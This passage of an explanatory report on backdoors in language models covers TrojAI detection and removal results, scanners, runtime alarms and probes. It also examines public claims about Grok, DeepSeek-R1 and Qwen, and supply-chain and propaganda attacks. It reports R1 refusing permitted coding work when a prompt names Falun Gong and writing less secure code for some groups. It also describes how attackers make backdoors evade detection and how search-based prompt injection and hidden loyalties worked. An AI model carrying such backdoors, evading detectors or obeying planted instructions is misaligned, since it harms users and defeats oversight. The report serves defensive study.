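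A good score is also weak evidence that a detection method will work against an attacker who knows the method. Indiana University researchers in TrojAI built an attack called GRASP that changes how a model responds to near-copies of the trigger, so that trigger inversion can't find the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found the same weakness in a new form of weight analysis, which needs no practice models and doesn't run the suspect model. On two small language models, the analysis ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It did so for none of 16 backdoors when the attacker kept the backdoor training out of the layers that the method scans and disguised those layers by filling them with random noise, and the backdoor worked every time. In eight of those 16 models, the trigger still ranked first at some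 individual place in the weights, so a better way of combining the readings from different places might find it.

### Natural trojans

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and many came from natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model acquires without an attacker. Trigger inversion searches for any small change that reliably alters a model's answer, and even a clean model may have one. In object detectors, researchers could find patches that fooled clean models more than half the time. The triggers they recovered from trojaned models often worked only 50–70% of the time, so they could not tell clean models from trojaned ones by success rate alone.

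The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones by checking whether a recovered trigger uses features that already distinguish the two classes. Suppose two people in a face-recognition system differ only in their noses. If a patch makes the system mistake the first person for the second by adding the second person's nose, the trigger is probably natural. If a yellow square has the same effect, it is suspicious. Ex-Ray makes this comparison on the network's internal neurons, and it improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

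TrojAI's test team also made natural trojans rarer by training many models to resist adversarial examples. Most developers don't do this as thoroughly, so a scanner might raise more false alarms on ordinary models than it did in the tests. Some of these alarms would still be useful to the owner, because a sticker that makes a car's model misread a stop sign is dangerous even if nobody planted the weakness.

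### Removing a backdoor

A buyer could try to remove any backdoor without first finding out whether there is one. Goldwasser and three colleagues published a paper on removal without detection in 2025, and Reese and colleagues cite Goldwasser's work as evidence that removal might avoid some of the difficulties of detection. TrojAI scored attempts at removal with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

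For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so fidelity measures only how much accuracy the model keeps. For language models, accuracy was the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The best fidelity on a leaderboard of language-model entries up to December 2024 was 0.52. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had trojans and nine were clean, so even a program that returned every model unchanged would average 0.43, scoring 0 on each trojaned model and 1 on each clean one. After the best entry's treatment, the triggers still worked 66% of the time. The entry that weakened the triggers most reduced this to 41%, but the models it treated scored 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing achieves on a test with four options.

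Results were much better for image classifiers. SRI's best method scored 0.97, compared with 0.52 for pruning the weights. But SRI's method corrects the network's internal activations as each image comes in, so the backdoor stays in the weights. SRI also trained the method on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with trojans. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. Language models have seen some progress since *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training on a model's internal activations that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

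### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner for open-weight language models that doesn't need a set of practice models. It combines three signals:

- Memorised text. The scanner gets the model to produce text freely, in the hope that it will repeat some of the poisoned examples from its training, and looks for strings that keep recurring.
- Output probabilities. A real trigger changes how the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the scanner tests each recurring string for this effect.
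- Attention. This is the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one, and a trigger can leave a recognisable pattern in it.

The scanner was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. The detection rate is good for a method that starts with no knowledge of the trigger. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

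The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers stored in the weights, and it has no formal guarantee. It may miss a trigger that depends on context, or a backdoor that an attacker has trained not to respond to near-matches of its trigger. A backdoor that activates when the input passes a certain length, like the one in *MetaBackdoor*, has no recurring string for the scanner to find.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by meaning. The trigger was text that showed an obsession with a fictional franchise, in this case Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 pieces of text, of at most 30 tokens each. Only one was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book that would not have triggered it. A scanner that depends on memorised text would have had very little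 to use here, though longer samples might have revealed more. The researchers did not run the full scanner on the samples.

### Alarms while the model is running

A company can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. *ConfGuard* (2025) does this by exploiting the same habit as BAIT. When a backdoor produces a fixed payload, the model is nearly certain of every token in turn, a pattern that the paper calls sequence lock. ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have had a top probability $p_i$ above a threshold $\tau$:

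$$c_i=\begin{cases}c_{i-1}+1 & \text{if } p_i>\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens that the model generates with high confidence and stops the output if the count exceeds a set length. A single uncertain token resets the count, because normal writing usually has points where several continuations are reasonable.

ConfGuard's check adds little computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. If the set length is ten tokens, a harmful command of eight tokens gets through, but a shorter one would interrupt more harmless text. A model reciting a standard software licence may give each word as high a probability as one reciting a payload. ConfGuard would also have difficulty detecting a backdoor that makes the model write a different piece of insecure code each time, because no fixed sequence would appear.

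Other runtime checks read the model's internal activations. TrojAI researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of 40 language models with trojans. The average AUC was 0.935 at each trojan's best layer, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. It was weaker when the payload could appear anywhere after the trigger (0.865) than when it always came immediately after (0.998). These probes were trained on examples that contained the trigger, so the results show that the signal exists but not that a defender could find it without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 0.99 on sleeper-agent models, including some trained on general contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. But those models came from controlled experiments, and probes might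 do worse on a backdoor designed to avoid them.

Even an accurate runtime detector can produce mostly false alarms if triggers are rare, as with the activation detector of Vyas and colleagues. At its error rates (92% of triggered episodes caught, 3% of clean ones flagged) and with one triggered episode in 1,000, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.92\times0.001}{0.92\times0.001+0.03\times0.999}\approx0.03.$$

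The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be right. Catching every triggered episode instead of 92% of them would still leave 97% of alarms false.

The same detector is more informative when it raises no alarm. The chance that an episode contains the trigger then falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 12,000. That figure assumes the detector catches 92% of the attacker's triggers, but an attacker who has tested a backdoor against the detector could make the true detection rate much lower.

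Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. A coding agent could pause and ask its user to approve the next command, which takes a few seconds, but a car that suddenly hands control to its driver could cause an accident.

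## Reports from models in public use

Scanners and runtime alarms can find a backdoor, but somebody may also come across one in a model that people already use. In 2025, several people claimed that this had happened with Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. None of these claims confirms that an outside party deliberately trained a backdoor into a production model.

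### Published jailbreaks as triggers

The claims all involve a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who publishes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) on GitHub and X. If a developer trains a model on these pages, certain words in them might become triggers that make the model answer without restrictions.

Banerjee, who works on AI policy at the research organisation IAPS, writes that xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X that were full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that one short tag was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. He gives no test results and no response from xAI. He also says there is no evidence that Pliny meant to poison anything, so even if the account is right, the weakness is closer to a natural trojan than to a planted backdoor.

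Grok could also have found the jailbreaks by searching. Willison writes in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* that when Grok 3 was new, it apparently looked up relevant posts on X for every answer. He cites Fabian Stelzer, who reported that anyone could post an instruction alongside a made-up keyword, and Grok would follow it whenever a user's prompt contained the keyword. In Stelzer's example, Grok answered with a haiku praising a product. To the user this looks just like a backdoor, but the behavior was not trained into the model's weights. If Grok 4 was searching X when people tried the tag, the same thing may have happened.

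Search is the more likely explanation for the behaviour of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Pliny's claim that he used the model's search tool to feed it instructions he had "seeded into the internet months ago". Some observers called this data poisoning. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classified it as indirect prompt injection, but added that it could become poisoning if a model were trained on the GitHub pages containing the instructions. A developer can stop a prompt injection by blocking the page or switching off search, but may have to retrain a poisoned model.

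The case for poisoned training data is stronger for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) describe a prompt that asked R1 to look into Pliny's work on other models and then behave as those models had. They say the prompt worked without an internet connection, and conclude that R1 must have been trained on Pliny's GitHub repository, which contained jailbreaks for more than 25 models. They also note that Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, predicted in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models.

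If the model really was offline, search can't explain the result. But the prompt may simply have been another jailbreak that worked on R1. Fortune (2025) reported a few days earlier that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1 and found big holes in its safeguards. Suppose that a prompt like Pliny's would work 80% of the time on a model that had never trained on his repository, and 95% of the time on one that had. Somebody who started out thinking the two equally likely should, after one success, put the chance that R1 had trained on the repository at

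$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.80}\approx54\%.$$

(These numbers are invented.) The timing is weak evidence, because any model released that month with fairly recent training text would have fitted Romano's prediction. The confirmation that Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator list is Figueroa's own post on X about the same result.

R1 may well still have trained on the repository, because public code is a common source of training text. A model that has learned about Pliny might comply when asked to behave like the models he has jailbroken. Researchers can easily test whether this helps the prompt work, since anyone with enough computing power can run R1 offline. They could send it the same harmful requests alone, with Pliny's prompt, and with a copy of the prompt that names an invented person. If the invented name worked equally well, the prompt would be an ordinary jailbreak.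 If only the real name worked, that would be good evidence that R1 had learned something about him in training, though not that anyone had intended it to.

### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a much better-documented case. The American security company ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 model directly from its published weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added a phrase to the system prompt about who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, which was irrelevant to the task. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, including one without the phrase, for a total of 30,250 answers per model.

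R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The published figures give an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. R1 gave 250 answers for each version of the phrase, so 68 of the Tibet answers were vulnerable, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give.

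A gap of that size is weak evidence by itself. If each rate comes from 250 independent answers, chance would produce a gap at least as large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. With 120 phrases, three or four such gaps would be expected even if none of the phrases had any effect. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant differences for several phrases, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, but doesn't explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons. The pattern across phrases is more convincing, because those that made the code worse were on topics where the researchers had some reason to expect bias. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger effects.

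The researchers used another language model to score the code, and checked its scores against a person's for 85 randomly chosen answers. The scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Errors that were equally common for every phrase would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But the scoring model might mark code more harshly when the code itself mentions Tibet, and 85 answers spread over 121 phrases are too few to rule this out.

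CrowdStrike also gave R1 a larger task, building a website for a Uyghur community, and repeated the request several times. Every version had severe security flaws. In one, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in, and 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

When the prompt mentioned Falun Gong, R1 refused to write code 45% of the time. It often worked out a detailed plan in its written reasoning before replying that it could not help. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights. CrowdStrike's term for this, "intrinsic kill switch", suggests more intent than the evidence shows.

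CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause of the insecure code, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write it. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model on one narrow thing changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to respond negatively to certain political topics, and the negative association may have spread to code. This explanation is plausible but untested. R1's training data may instead have contained worse code, or less code, in text that mentions these topics.

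The effect is also a poor match for a planted backdoor. The backdoors in Kerkoporta's more heavily poisoned coding agents ran the attacker's command at least 84% of the time on unfamiliar projects, while the phrase about Tibet led to vulnerable code in about eight more answers per 100. An attacker might prefer a weak effect because it is harder to notice, but would then have to find and exploit a different flaw each time.

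If somebody did plant this behaviour, the most obvious suspect would be DeepSeek itself rather than an outsider. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the finding alongside Grok, where suspicion also falls on the developer. In a Grok case described in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said that the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. Testing the model can't show whether such an explanation is true, because deliberate and accidental training may produce the same answers.

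### Malware and propaganda

Several other kinds of attack are often called AI backdoors, although they don't change the model's learned behaviour. One example is the malicious files on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Some file formats let a model file carry malware that runs when somebody loads the file, and anyone with an account can upload one. The attacker gets access to the machine straight away, even if the model doesn't work, which may be why none of the examples that Reese and colleagues mention relied on a hidden trigger.

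Miasma, a worm that spread through software repositories in June 2026, required much more access. Microsoft (2026) describes how the attackers took over an automated system that Red Hat, a software company, used to publish its code, and released malicious versions of 32 packages through it. The malware ran as soon as a developer installed one, and searched the computer for passwords and access keys, including keys for Anthropic's models. It then used the stolen keys to publish infected versions of other packages. It also planted a decoy key, and could delete the victim's files if it detected that someone had used it.

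A few days later, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's own repositories. Constantin (2026) reports in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that the malware planted there targeted AI coding agents. Security researchers cited in TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) say the attackers got in with credentials that had been stolen in May and never replaced. Microsoft told reporters it had removed some repositories while it investigated and had notified a small number of customers.

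Even where the Miasma worm reached users of coding agents, it attacked the software around the model and left the weights unchanged. It aimed to steal credentials, especially for cloud services. In ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks*, researchers at the security company Cloudsmith say that the worm relied on stolen credentials and other developers' trust in familiar publishers, and exploited no flaw in GitHub or the package registry.

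An attacker with the same kind of access could replace a model's weights or add poisoned examples to its fine-tuning data, if the stolen credentials open the systems where the company keeps them. Miasma therefore shows that real criminals can get the access that some laboratory attacks require, but not that they want to use it this way. They can use stolen cloud credentials immediately, whereas they may wait months to find out whether poisoning training data worked.

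The worm also exposed a weakness in one proposed defence. Banerjee recommends that developers keep signed records of how they trained each model and regularly compare the weights in use with a reference hash, which would detect weights swapped after training. But the infected Red Hat packages had genuine signatures, because the attackers had published them through Red Hat's own system. A signature shows which system produced a file, so it doesn't help if an attacker controlled that system.

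Spreading propaganda through chatbots does not require breaking into a system. The best-known example is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles apparently meant for AI companies' web crawlers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, warned about the network's influence on chatbots, but Banerjee points out that NewsGuard did not release its prompts, so nobody could repeat the test. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. References to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on which there was little reliable information, and the researchers think chatbots use these sites when they find nothing better. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model.

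Even if the Pravda articles had reached the training data, repeating their propaganda to everyone who asks about a topic would not be a backdoor. But the network is evidence that its operators have the motive and capacity to poison training data. They can publish far more than the 500,000 documents that gave Hu and colleagues their most reliable backdoor, although the articles would still have to pass a developer's filters.

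### Testing by developers and governments

Banerjee says that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have been building evaluations for blatant political bias. Testers ask a model about sensitive topics many times and look for a consistent slant. These evaluations would probably miss the effect CrowdStrike found, because it appeared in the security of the code and not in any political statement. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding agent in the setting where they plan to use it rather than rely on public benchmarks.

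A developer, unlike outsiders, could also run its whole training set through the finished model and look for misbehaviour, as Banerjee suggests. If a poisoned document contains the trigger, this test would include it and might reveal the payload. Processing the data again would take roughly a third of the computing power used for training, and generating answers to test would take more. The developer would also need a copy of the data that hasn't been altered since training, and some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. Banerjee doesn't know whether companies would do this by default.

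The largest public effort by governments is TrojAI, which did not certify commercial products. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. They also advise combining these tests with checks on where data and models came from, filters while the model runs, and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

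Readers can judge a developer's or government agency's statement that it found no backdoor in a model only if they know which triggers and payloads the testers looked for, and how many planted backdoors the same method had caught. Tests of how easily a Chinese open-weight model can be jailbroken, or how often it repeats official positions, do not check for backdoors. Jailbreak tests like the one on R1 measure how weak a model's safeguards are for all users, and a model could do well on them while still containing a backdoor.

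### Why there may be cases nobody knows about

How reassuring the lack of a confirmed case among these reports is depends, as with a scanner's clean result, on the chance of discovery. Let $q$ be the chance that a backdoor in a production model becomes public, and suppose that $N$ models have one. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of them becomes public is

$$(1-q)^N.$$

For ten backdoored models, this is about 60% if $q=5\%$ and about 0.1% if $q=50\%$. Nobody knows the value of $q$, but it is probably low for a carefully hidden backdoor, because someone has to set it off, recognise that the result is more than an ordinary mistake, trace it to the training and disclose it. A company that finds poison in its own model has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency that planted the backdoor would not announce it. Banerjee makes the same point about sabotage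 between states, where the most successful operations may never become public.

Experiments with planted behaviour also suggest that $q$ could be low. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites Lamerton and Roger (2026), who fine-tuned Qwen models to favour a particular party under certain conditions. With realistic levels of access, auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers could not tell these models from ordinary ones. Questioning the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

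The chance of discovering a backdoor depends heavily on how often its trigger occurs. Banerjee thinks testers would quite plausibly catch a backdoor that put flaws into all American code, because so many ordinary prompts would set it off. One that responded only to an obscure phrase could stay hidden for years, but it would affect only the few projects that contained the phrase. The absence of public cases is therefore better evidence against frequently triggered backdoors than against rarely triggered ones.

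Outsiders would struggle to prove a backdoor attack even after finding suspicious behaviour. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so CrowdStrike could measure the model's insecure code but could not trace it to particular training examples. For closed models such as Grok 4, outsiders have neither the weights nor the training data.

Searching the training data for a trigger and its payload might not show whether a model has a backdoor either. In two experiments, such a search would have found nothing. Banerjee describes the first, in which a model prompted to like owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference transfers only when both models start from the same base model. In the other experiment, researchers trained a model on data that matched the good Terminator from the second film. When they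 told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film, although no training example had paired that year with that behaviour.

Intent is harder still to establish. A poisoned document may be an attack, a joke, a published jailbreak or part of a research project, and the model learns from it in the same way. To show that an outsider planted a backdoor on purpose, investigators would need to find the examples that caused the behaviour, trace them to whoever supplied them, and find evidence of that person's aim, such as messages or records of earlier tests. Pliny's statement about Qwen comes closest to such evidence, since he said openly that he had planted the text, but he also said that the model had found it through search.
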